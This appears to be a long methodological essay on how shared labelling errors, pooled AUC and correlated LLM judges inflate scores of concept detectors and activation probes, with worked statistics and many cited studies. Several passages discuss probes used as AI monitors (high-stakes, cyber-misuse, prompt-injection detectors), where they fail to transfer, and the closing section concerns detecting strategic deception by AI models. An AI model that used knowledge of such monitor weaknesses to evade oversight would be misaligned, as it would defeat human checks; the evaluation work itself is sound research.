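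Shared errors can inflate a score even when the labels are very accurate. Suppose a concept appears in 1% of texts, and an annotator misses half of those texts but never marks the concept where it is absent. The labels are 99.5% accurate. A detector that reproduces them exactly has an apparent sensitivity of 100% but a true sensitivity of 50%.

When the reference gives no false positives, the true sensitivity is

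s × (apparent sensitivity) + (1 − s) × x,

where s is the reference's sensitivity and x is the share of the cases missed by the reference that the detector finds. Obradović applied this kind of reasoning to BinaxNOW, a rapid antigen test for COVID-19 that manufacturer and regulator had compared with laboratory PCR tests. Its apparent false negative rate was 15.4%. Obradović assumed, from earlier research, that PCR finds 90% of infections and gives no false positives. If the rapid test found none of the infections that PCR missed, it would detect 0.9 × 84.6%, or 76.1%, of all infections and miss 23.9%. Few people tested positive on the rapid test and negative on PCR, so it cannot have found many of them, and the lower limit is 20%. The whole range lies above the reported rate. A shared cause is likely, because PCR mostly misses an infection when the swab has picked up no virus, and a rapid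 test on a swab from the same place would then miss it too.

### Incorporation bias and conditional dependence

Medical statisticians have studied this problem for decades and distinguish two ways a test and its reference can be linked. One is *incorporation bias*, which arises when the test's result is part of the evidence for the reference diagnosis. This happens, for instance, when doctors see a blood test's result before deciding who has the disease the test is meant to detect. The search example in which BM25's own top ten results define the relevant documents is the extreme case.

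A milder version occurs when annotators see a detector's suggestions. Suppose the detector is 80% accurate and the annotators, judging for themselves, are 90% accurate, with independent errors. They would agree with the detector on 74% of cases. If they accept its suggestion without checking half of the time, agreement rises to 87% and label accuracy falls to 85%. The score then exceeds the ceiling, so an outside audit of the labels would expose the problem.

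*Conditional dependence* needs no such contact. Two tests are conditionally independent if, among people who have the disease, one test's result does not help to predict the other's, and the same is true among people who do not have it. Tests that rely on the same sample or the same bodily reaction often violate this. Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, set out formulas that Vacek published in 1985. If S₁ and S₂ are the two sensitivities, then among people with the disease

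P(both positive) = S₁S₂ + c,

where c is the covariance between the results, which is zero for independent tests. The chance that both are wrong also rises by c, so each point of covariance adds two points to agreement among these people. A second covariance does the same among people without the disease.

A constructed case in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* compares a test that has 80% sensitivity with a reference that finds half of all infections and gives no false positives. If their errors are independent, both are positive for 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of infected people. That is 80% of those the reference finds, so the apparent sensitivity is correct. With a moderate correlation of 0.4 among infected people, c is 0.08 and both are positive for 48%. The apparent sensitivity is then 96%, so the test seems to miss only 4% of infections instead of 20%.

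For concept detectors, a hard passage can cause shared errors, as the bad swab does. Two annotators may both miss finance when a text only alludes to it, even if they have never seen each other's work and share no lineage.

### Latent class models

When no perfect reference exists, statisticians often estimate the error rates of several imperfect tests together. A *latent class model* treats the truth as a hidden variable and estimates the prevalence and error rates that best explain the pattern of results. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests can be enough if researchers apply both to two populations with different rates of disease. Each population yields four counts with a fixed total, so two populations supply six independent numbers. That matches the number of unknowns, which are the false positive and false negative rates of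 each test and the prevalence in each population. An evaluator could treat two annotators as the tests, and passages from a business site and a travel site as the populations.

The method assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations and that the tests' errors are conditionally independent. Hui and Walter thought the second assumption reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own example, however, compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, in a school district and a sanatorium. Obradović reports that Vacek argued these tests may share errors because both depend on the body's reaction to tuberculin. The model's estimates of the false negative rates, 3.4% and 3.1%, were still close to the 3.0% and 3.3% found in 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis. Shared misses therefore seem to have done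 little harm here, but the evidence for this comes from the cultures and covers only false negatives.

Shared errors bias a latent class model's estimates because the model counts agreement as evidence of accuracy. If the finance team fitted one to its detector's outputs and its labelling model's labels, a hidden class containing both finance and river banks would explain the data perfectly. The latent class model would then estimate that the labelling model makes no errors, because nothing in the calculation connects the hidden class to the word "finance".

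Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 data sets to measure the bias that shared errors cause. Each data set had four tests, of which the first two shared errors among people with the disease. A model that assumed independence overestimated the sensitivity of those two tests by a median of 9 percentage points, and by up to about 40 in the worst settings. It also underestimated the specificity of the other two tests. Its 95% intervals for the sensitivities of the first two tests contained the true value about 18% of the time across all data sets. Larger data sets lowered this coverage, to about 5% with 5,000 people per data set.

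The usual checks of fit did not reveal which tests were linked. The best of three tools, a plot of leftover correlations, flagged the linked pair in 12.1% of data sets and the unlinked third and fourth tests in 64.9%. Okkaoglu and colleagues explain that the model tends to fit the pair with the highest agreement first, treating the linked tests as accurate and leaving the misfit with the others. The checks worked better when the unlinked tests were much more accurate than the linked ones. By analogy, if two similar language models and two independent people label the same passages, a latent class model could overestimate the language models' accuracy and attribute the mismatch to errors by the people.

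*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) found that the bias from ignoring dependence is generally small when the factor affecting both tests has a moderate effect. According to *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming independence is still much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect. These results may carry over to annotators who merely find the same passages hard. They are less reassuring for a detector trained to reproduce its annotator, because training has made the dependence about as strong as it can.

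Without outside knowledge, models that allow for dependence need at least four tests to estimate all their parameters. Dendukuri and Joseph used two tests for a parasite on 162 Cambodian refugees to Canada. The stool examination was positive in 25% of them and the blood test in 77%. These results are equally compatible with a perfect stool examination, a perfect blood test, or an infection rate of 100%. To choose among such explanations, they added expert opinion about each test's accuracy, expressed as probability distributions. They warn that these opinions would still influence the estimates even with an infinite sample. A latent class model can therefore combine annotators' labels with outside knowledge about the annotators, but it cannot replace that knowledge.

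### Pooling concepts can inflate AUC

A score can be too high even when every label is correct. Suppose an evaluator tests two concepts on 1,000 texts each. The first concept is present in 500 of its texts and the second in 10. A detector whose output doesn't depend on the text gives 0.50 every time for the first concept and 0.01 every time for the second. Its outputs are the same within each concept, so each concept's AUC is 0.50.

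Now suppose the evaluator pools all 2,000 scores and calculates one AUC. There are 510 positive and 1,490 negative cases, which make 759,900 pairs. A positive case of the common concept outranks a negative case of the rare one in 500 × 990 = 495,000 pairs. The scores tie in 259,900 pairs, each of which counts as half, and the order is wrong in only 5,000. The pooled AUC is

(495,000 + 129,950) / 759,900 ≈ 0.82.

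The detector has earned this figure only by knowing which concept is more common.

The effect can be stronger with a large concept list. Suppose a library has 33,732 concepts, as many as Steerling-8B, and their frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the second most common concept is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. Scoring by frequency alone would then give a pooled AUC of about 0.91. Without knowing how Guide Labs calculated its single AUC of 96.2%, a reader cannot tell whether scoring by frequency alone would have given 50% or close to 90% on the same test.

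Calculating the AUC separately for each concept and averaging the results removes this inflation, although the AUCs for concepts with few positive cases will be noisy. An evaluator who prefers a pooled AUC can report the score of a frequency-only detector next to it.

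## What changed when test labels came from a different annotator

Researchers have measured how much the scores of text classifiers, image classifiers and search engines change when a different annotator labels the test set. The effects range from almost no change to a reversed ranking. Few of these experiments involved concept detectors, and some changed more than the annotator, so not all of the results apply here.

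### Text from new people

Geva, Goldberg and Berant tested whether language models do worse on examples from people who contributed nothing to the training set. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), they trained BERT-base, a small language model, on three crowdsourced datasets. The task in MNLI is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the other two datasets are multiple-choice tests. For each dataset, they held out all the examples from five minor contributors, trained on the rest, and compared accuracy on the held-out examples with accuracy on a random held-out set of the same size. They repeated this with five groups of contributors.

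| Dataset | Examples | Annotators | Change in accuracy across the five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | −23.3 to −12.4 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | −9.5 to +6.5 points |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | −4.6 to +2.5 points |

Accuracy on OpenBookQA fell for all five groups, although the groups were small and the largest drop comes from only about 44 questions. To check whether the new annotators had simply written harder questions, Geva and colleagues held out one prolific annotator at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of that person's examples into the training set. Accuracy on the person's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points on the two multiple-choice datasets, so the model had lacked exposure to that person's way of writing, and the questions were not inherently too hard. On MNLI this made little difference, perhaps because the dataset is much larger and its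 annotators shared the work more evenly.

These annotators wrote the questions as well as the answers, so a new annotator also meant new text. A team that hires new people to label existing passages should not expect a 23-point drop from that alone. The result is more relevant to pipelines like Khan and Misri's, in which one language model writes all the messages, because a detector could learn that model's writing patterns in the same way.

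### Corrected labels for photographs

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets. One was the ImageNet validation set, which has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes. They used a trained ResNet-50 model to flag 5,440 suspicious labels and showed each image to five crowd workers. The workers rejected 2,916 of the labels. For 1,428 of these images, a majority chose the label the model had suggested.

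The researchers then rescored 34 published ImageNet models with the corrected labels. The ranking was largely unchanged on the whole test set but nearly reversed on the 1,428 corrected images. On those images, NASNet, a large model, fell from first to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The models that had scored best on them by the original labels were the ones that best reproduced the pipeline's mistakes. This closely parallels circular scoring, because all 34 models had been trained on ImageNet's own labels.

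The way the researchers selected the images probably exaggerates the reversal. An image counted as corrected only if ResNet-50 contradicted the original label and people agreed with ResNet-50. This favours models that resemble ResNet-50, which itself rose from 20th to second. Northcutt and colleagues saw the same pattern among 13 models on CIFAR-10, a dataset of smaller images, but a model had flagged those images too, and only 18 had a clear replacement label.

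The stable overall ranking is also weaker evidence than it seems. Experts who spent over a minute on each image found fault with 16% of a random sample of unflagged labels, often because two labels applied to the same image. Northcutt and colleagues therefore put the true error rate nearer 20%, but their corrections replaced only about 3% of the labels. They calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if corrected images made up 9% of the test set. Model rankings on a concept-detection test could likewise stay the same when few labels are wrong but change when many are.

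### Search engines that contain a judge

In search evaluation, an annotator reads a query and a document and decides whether the document is relevant. This resembles concept detection, with a query in place of a concept. Language models now do some of this labelling. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) describes two entries by one team in TREC 2024, the evaluation campaign in which organisers tried out the grading tool Umbrela.

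The team designed its first entry to exploit automatic grading. They pooled the top 20 results from each of 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them, and ordered them mainly by GPT-4o's preferences. This entry came fifth under Umbrela's grades and 28th under human ones. For the second entry, the team used a language model to re-rank a baseline system's results. This moved the baseline from ninth to fourth under human grades and from seventh to third under Umbrela's. The second improvement was real, but Umbrela's grades alone could not have shown the difference between the two entries. People judged only 27 queries, so the exact places are uncertain.

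Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they order differently, so it runs from −1 to 1. Between Umbrela's ranking and the human one, τ was 0.89 for all 75 entries but 0.51 among the top 20. Comparing many systems of very different quality produces a high τ even if the judge cannot tell the good ones apart. The same would apply to a comparison of concept detectors that included several poor baselines.

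When Dietz and colleagues had Umbrela grade results it had re-sorted, τ among the top 20 systems was 0.44, not much lower than the 0.51 before the re-sorting. Most of the disagreement about the best systems was therefore present even without the circularity.

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested whether a language-model judge favours search systems that use language models, including models other than the judge. They took 97 queries with human relevance labels and re-ranked the top 100 BM25 results with several language models. They also built "oracle" rankings by sorting the results by human label, and made weaker versions by swapping good and bad results. Gemini models then judged all the rankings. The table gives the scores for the 43 queries from 2019, on a ranking measure with a maximum of 1.

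| Ranking | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, no language model | 0.506 | 0.712 | +0.206 |
| RankT5 | 0.731 | 0.916 | +0.185 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 | +0.200 |
| Oracle without swaps | 0.892 | 0.864 | −0.028 |

The oracle scored above the language-model rankers under the human labels and below them under Gemini's. Balog and colleagues read this as a clear bias towards rankers that use language models. But BM25 gained as much as those rankers did, which suggests that much of their gain may come from Gemini being more lenient in general, though they had less room to rise. The oracle also had an advantage under the human labels because the researchers had sorted its results by those labels, mistakes included. It would probably have lost some of that advantage with any new annotator, human or machine.

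Another experiment in the same paper found no bias, so using two models from the same family does not always inflate a score. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the documents in 4,000 query–document pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did not rate the rewritten versions as more relevant than the originals.

In *DoGMaTiQ*, changing the model family seemed to help. The study scored 59 report-writing systems by how many questions from a fixed list their reports answered. Ten of the systems used a Llama-based method that drafts such questions for itself. When Llama also wrote the test questions, those ten received inflated scores, and the resulting ranking had a τ of 0.319 with the ranking from human-written questions. With test questions by Claude, τ was 0.734, though Claude may also have written better questions. The two versions matched equally well overall, with a τ of 0.505, when compared with a ranking for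 which people had both written the questions and checked the answers, but Claude's version ordered the top systems better.

### Preference leakage

Developers often train a small "student" model on a large model's answers and then have the same or a related large model judge the student. Li, Sun and colleagues (*Preference Leakage*, 2025) measured whether such judges favour their own students. They trained each student on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, then had those three models judge contests between the students.

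The leakage score compares two judges' win rates for the same student. If GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%, GPT-4o's figure is 10 points, or 20%, above the average of 50%. The score is the mean of this excess across both judges, each measured on its own student. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell as the judge became less closely related to the model that wrote the training answers.

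| Relation between judge and writer of the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero even when the judge had written the training answers, so the bias depends on the model. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges favoured answers from their own family in all four families it tested. The leakage score uses no human judgements, so a high score shows that two judges disagree but not which one is wrong.

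These percentages do not apply to concept detection, because much of the bias came from style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the score for a GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. A concept detector outputs only a yes, a no or a number, so a judge has no style to prefer. Leakage was also lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics.

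The second row of the table is more relevant because it shows that the judge's preferences reached the student through an intermediate model with little loss of strength. This supports treating a derived model as the same annotator as its source, as with the Atlas annotator, which learned from Mistral's tags.

### How often different models make the same error

A model from another company may still be wrong about the same cases as the original annotator. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. One had 349 models and about 12,000 questions, and the other had 71 models and about 14,000. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random guessing would have given 13% and 33%.

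Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 7 points more often on the first leaderboard and 2 points more on the second. More accurate models had more similar errors. Kim and colleagues report that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found this pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model.

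With yes-or-no concept labels, two models that get the same case wrong always give the same answer, so how much their errors agree depends only on whether they are wrong on the same cases. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with the correlation φ between two models' errors. It is 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same cases and 0 if one model's errors do not help to predict the other's. Nine models from seven companies classified 1,000 sentence pairs from MNLI, each of which 100 people had labelled. The average φ was 0.39. Model pairs from the same company averaged only slightly more, at 0.44. The three highest values were all for models from different companies, including 0.60 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

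Kohli converts φ into the number of independent judges that k correlated judges are worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine judges with an average φ of 0.391 provide as much information as 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise this number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time, so a team that checks only disagreements will miss these errors.

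Kohli counted any departure from the human majority as an error, but many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. Yet on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges, which implies a φ of about 0.30. Kohli also estimates that human panels are about twice as independent as the models, though this comparison is biased in people's favor because their own majority defined the right answers.

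*SynthAVE* (2026) is closer to concept detection because it concerns labels for product attributes in online shops. Across 21 judge configurations, the correlation between errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Together, the 21 were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, although the panel beat each individual judge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

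Models can also err in the same direction. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had small versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen judge whether passages were relevant to a query. Depending on the model and the year of the data, the models called 19% to 45% of the passages relevant when human assessors had not, and made the opposite error on only 2% to 11%. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models overrated irrelevant passages that contained words from the query. The finance team's problem is much like this, because a labelling model from another company might also mistake a river bank for finance.

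### What a change of model family achieves

The correlations from *SynthAVE* give a rough idea of what relabelling with another model does to a score. Suppose a detector reproduces its annotator's labels exactly, and a second annotator with the same error rate relabels the test set. If the detector's error rate is d and the second annotator's is r, the share of cases that both get wrong is

b = dr + φ√(d(1 − d)r(1 − r)),

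and the agreement formula then gives the score.

| Who labels the test set | φ | Score if both are wrong on 10% | Score if both are wrong on 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original annotator | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| A model from the same family | 0.53 | 92% | 80% |
| A model from another family | 0.34 | 88% | 72% |
| An annotator with independent errors | 0 | 82% | 58% |
| *Detector's true accuracy* | | *90%* | *70%* |

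Relabelling the test set with any other model removes most of the inflation, and using a model from another family removes more. But the detector still shares errors with the new labels. With error rates of 10%, it repeats 41% of the errors made by a model from another family, compared with 10% if the errors were independent. The score ends up near the true accuracy because the shared errors raise it while the second model's other errors lower it. These effects may cancel on average over many concepts but not for a single one. If both models label every river bank as finance, the finance score will be as inflated as before. The benefit of a new family also varies by task, since Kohli found almost the same correlation within companies as between them.

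A small change in score after relabelling is therefore ambiguous. Fujikawa and Sato's probes, for example, lost little AUC when Claude Sonnet 5.5 replaced GPT-5 mini as the judge. GPT-5 mini may have labelled nearly everything correctly, or Claude may have made many of the same errors. Telling these explanations apart requires labels from a source other than these two models.

Rankings are usually less sensitive to the annotator than scores are. In *Judging the Judges*, Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025) collected 42 sets of machine-made relevance labels from eight research teams. Many of the sets ranked search systems similarly but gave them different absolute scores. Changing the annotator may therefore not affect a team's choice between two clearly unequal detectors, but it matters much more for a claim that a detector is 96% accurate.

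## Checking a probe

An evaluator can check whether a probe's score is circular in four steps, roughly in order of effort: find out who labelled the training and test activations, compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the text, test the probe on text from a new source, and test it against a new labeller. Many papers also report a control task, which detects memorisation but not labelling errors.

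### Who labelled the activations

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect hallucinations, the false details that language models make up. They gave Llama-3.3-70B and other models fact-seeking questions from the LongFact prompt set and their own extension of it. The models wrote long answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out these entities, searched the web for evidence, and labelled each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted the last two as hallucinations. The probe scores every token, and an entity's score is the highest among its tokens.

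Claude labelled the long answers in both the training set and the test set, so both use the same definition of hallucination. Obeso and colleagues checked Claude's labels in two ways. A human annotator who had not seen the labels agreed with 84% of a sample of 50, though with so small a sample the true disagreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 29%. The researchers also planted 904 factual errors in reworded Wikipedia passages. Claude found 729 of them, or 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

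Claude correctly labelled every planted error it picked out, so the 175 errors it missed were ones it never picked out. On long answers, the researchers score a probe only on the entities that Claude picked out, so missing an error that Claude also overlooked doesn't lower the probe's score. The probes' recall over all hallucinations is probably lower than the reported recall.

The false alarms could become errors shared by the training and test labels. Claude is instructed to be sceptical of very specific or obscure claims and to answer "Insufficient Information" if it cannot confirm one. A correct citation of a little-known article could then count as a hallucination in both sets of labels. A probe that responded to obscurity would be scored as correct for flagging that citation, just as the finance detector is scored as correct for flagging river banks.

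Obeso and colleagues published their labels, and other researchers have used them. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) trains probes for Qwen2.5-7B on the LongFact annotations, which it calls a reliable foundation. Similar results in the two papers would not be independent confirmation, because the training labels come from the same pipeline.

### Comparing the probe with a text-only classifier

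A text-only classifier is trained on the same labels as the probe, but its only input is the words of the text. Most versions use TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight if it is frequent in one text and rare in the others. If this classifier scores as well as the probe, the probe's score is not evidence that the probe detects anything beyond surface wording.

The comparison cannot measure labelling errors, because the text-only classifier learns them too. But the classifier's word weights can help locate them. In the finance example, "bank" would have a very high weight, and anyone who read some of the passages containing it would soon find mislabelled ones about rivers.

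In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compared 22 hallucination detectors on six datasets. Four put both a correct and a false answer in the prompt. A score based only on the wording of the answers reached an AUC of 0.98 on one of these four, HaluEval, and between 0.69 and 0.89 on the other three. It was no better than chance on the remaining two, HaluBench and RAGTruth, in which models had written their answers freely. Most detectors also fell to near chance on these two, though two trained probes reached about 0.91 on HaluBench.

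No method was significantly better than chance on RAGTruth. This may be partly because the probes had learned the habits of the automated judge that labelled HaluBench, whereas human experts labelled RAGTruth. RAGTruth also tests a different property, whether an answer is faithful to a supplied source, which may be harder for the probes to detect.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built probes that detect conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. While they were still building their training data, they tested it with a classifier that only counted words. The classifier correctly sorted 88.9% of about 8,000 short messages written by GPT-4o by stakes. Words like "crisis" and "emergency" indicated high stakes, and "minor" and "whiskers" indicated low stakes. The researchers removed messages that contained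 the most misleading words.

A TF-IDF classifier did much worse than the probe on text from outside sources, so the probe had learned more than word counts. But it still sometimes relied on single words. It classified a message about fetching a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and its classification changed when the researchers deleted "emergency".

### Control tasks and selectivity

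A probe can also score well by memorising which label goes with which word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a test for this. The evaluator creates a control task by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same in every sentence, and trains a second probe of the same design on this task. Since the labels have no meaning, the second probe can do well only by recognising words and memorising their labels. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

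Suppose a team wants to detect whether each word in a text is used in a financial sense. For the control task, it tosses a coin for each word in the vocabulary. "Bank" comes up yes and "loan" comes up no, so every "bank" is now a yes and every "loan" a no. The test set has 1,000 words, of which 900 also occur in the training set. A probe that memorises perfectly gets those 900 right and guesses half of the other 100, for a score of 95%. A probe that cannot memorise at all scores about 50%. The team compares two designs:

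| | Small probe | Large probe |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the real labels | 96% | 96% |
| Agreement with the random labels | 60% | 94% |
| Selectivity | 36 points | 2 points |

The large probe can memorise nearly everything, so its 96% on the real task is weak evidence that the model's activations represent finance, and the small probe's 96% is better evidence.

Hewitt and Liang found a similar contrast when they probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points.

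Selectivity does not reveal a systematic labelling error. Suppose the small probe has learned the labelling model's rule about "bank", and river banks make up 3% of the test words. The probe would score 93% against correct labels, with a selectivity of 33 points, but it scores 96% against the labelling model's labels, with a selectivity of 36. The control score is 60% in both cases because the coin tosses have nothing to do with the labelling model. The shared error therefore raises agreement and selectivity by the same 3 points. A smaller probe would not help, because a single rule about "bank" takes almost no capacity to learn.

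*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks do not resemble real language. In a control task, "love" would always be a noun or always be a verb, and the best model would only memorise.

Researchers can adapt the control to a cue they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state into a model would rescue its answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main results beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for another.

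This version would still miss the finance error. The passages that contain "bank" all have the same label, so shuffling labels among them would change nothing. But when every passage with a suspected cue has the same label, the team has a good reason to read some of those passages.

### Testing on a new source of text

*What are They Thinking?* used one language model and one prompt to generate the training, validation and test examples for its concept probes. The paper acknowledges that the test accuracy may be slightly misleading as a result. McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes on six outside datasets, including medical reports, social media posts and attempts to provoke harmful answers, and found a mean AUC of 0.916. Their probes therefore transfer well from messages generated by GPT-4o to other text, at least when GPT-4o supplies the labels.

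GPT-4o also helped choose the test cases. The researchers discarded any message that it was unsure about or scored from 4 to 7 on a ten-point scale of stakes. This leaves out borderline cases that a monitor would encounter in use, so it is likely to perform worse there than on the test.

Other probes transfer less well. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on trivia questions from TriviaQA and tested them on two other question sets. Across three models, the AUC was 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA. The paper notes that correctness often correlates with surface features such as answer length, a correlation that may not hold in another dataset. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) tested a detector that uses a model's attention patterns to find malicious instructions hidden in its input. Its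 developers had tuned it on text from GPT-4. The detector's average AUC was 0.97 on a set of single-turn prompts but 0.57 on a set that involved AI agents.

How well a probe transfers depends heavily on the concept. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on the other kinds for the same concept.

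| Concept | AUC on other kinds, generated text | AUC on other kinds, existing datasets |
|---|---|---|
| The situation is high-stakes | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| The reply could injure someone | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| The reply follows the user's instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

A reply can fail to follow an instruction in many unrelated ways, such as refusing without reason or embellishing a text, and learning to detect one of them does little to help a probe detect the others. For all three concepts, transfer looked better with generated text than with existing datasets, though the two columns also differ in how the examples were labeled.

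Checkervarty used four language models to write training data. The number of examples a probe needed depended heavily on the concept and the kind of conversation, but little on which model wrote the data. Data from a new model is therefore a weak test of transfer if it contains the same kinds of text as the old model's data.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports that probes trained only on records from a synthetic campaign worked well on new records from that campaign. Adding records from real deployment and outside vendors made all three probes better at detecting harm in held-out records from those sources. The mixed training set was slightly smaller than the original, so the improvement came from the variety of the records, not their number.

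### Testing against a new labeller

Most of these experiments changed the text and left open whether a probe had learned the concept or its labeller's version of it. McKenzie and colleagues concede that their probes "may simply learn to replicate GPT-4o's specific interpretation". To address this, members of their team rated 20 messages from each outside dataset, with two people rating each message. The raters agreed with GPT-4o on 86.7% of the labels and with each other on 77.6%.

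The raters agreed more with GPT-4o than with each other, as we would expect if they departed from its labels independently. Two raters who each agreed with GPT-4o on 86.7% of the messages would then agree with each other on 0.867² + 0.133², or about 77%. If they had shared an objection to GPT-4o's labels, they would have agreed with each other more often. This is reasonable evidence against a large systematic error, although the sample is small and the raters had helped to define the concept.

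Obeso and colleagues also tested their probes against labels from other sources. On TriviaQA and MATH, a set of mathematics problems, a language model compared each answer with a known correct one, which is much easier than checking facts on the web. The table gives AUCs for their linear probes and for the best of three measures of the probed model's uncertainty, such as how much its answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly.

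| Test set | Labels | Llama-3.1-8B: probe | Best uncertainty measure | Llama-3.3-70B: probe | Best uncertainty measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Claude with web search | 0.854 | 0.760 | 0.867 | 0.714 |
| HealthBench | Claude with web search | 0.856 | 0.665 | 0.873 | 0.647 |
| TriviaQA | Known answers | 0.918 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 0.842 |
| MATH | Known answers | 0.845 | 0.852 | 0.864 | 0.793 |

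The probes did as well on HealthBench, a set of medical questions that the researchers did not use in training, as on LongFact, so they can handle a new source of text. But Claude labelled both sets, and the smaller model's probe beat the uncertainty measures only on these two. The uncertainty measures were not trained on Claude's labels, so they could not learn its mistakes, and part of the probe's lead could come from repeating them. Another possible reason for the lead is that the uncertainty measures work better on short answers.

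The probes learned more than Claude's labelling habits. A stronger version, which also trains small adapters inside the model, beat the uncertainty measures on all four sets for both models. The probes in the table were trained partly on TriviaQA questions, but in another experiment the researchers trained probes only on long answers that Claude had labelled. On TriviaQA, these probes scored within 0.05 of probes trained on TriviaQA itself.

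The researchers also had Claude Opus 4 relabel 224 of the long answers. The AUC rose slightly, from 0.910 to 0.923 for the smaller model and from 0.933 to 0.941 for the larger. If the probes had depended heavily on mistakes specific to Claude 4 Sonnet, the AUC should have fallen. But the two Claude models may share errors, since neither can confirm a fact that is not online.

The planted-error test makes it possible to estimate how high an honest score could be. Suppose 300 of 1,000 entities are really false and Claude labels them all correctly, but it also flags 15.8% of the 700 true ones, or about 111. There are then 411 entities labelled as hallucinations. A perfect detector would rank the 300 false ones above every entity labelled as supported. It would rank the 111 false alarms no higher than other true entities, so it would win only half of those comparisons. Its AUC would be

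(300 + 55.5) / 411 ≈ 0.865.

With 400 false entities, the figure would be 0.904. The stronger probe for Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.905 on LongFact. So if Claude's false-alarm rate was the same on these answers, and fewer than about 40% of the entities were really false, the probe must have repeated some of Claude's false alarms. A few hundred careful human labels would settle the question.

### Deception probes

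For some concepts, the error is in the rule that assigns the labels, so a new labeller does not help. One example is strategic deception, which Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. Researchers usually collect examples by prompting a model to say something false and labelling the answer deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that such labels often reflect what the model was told to do rather than what it intended.

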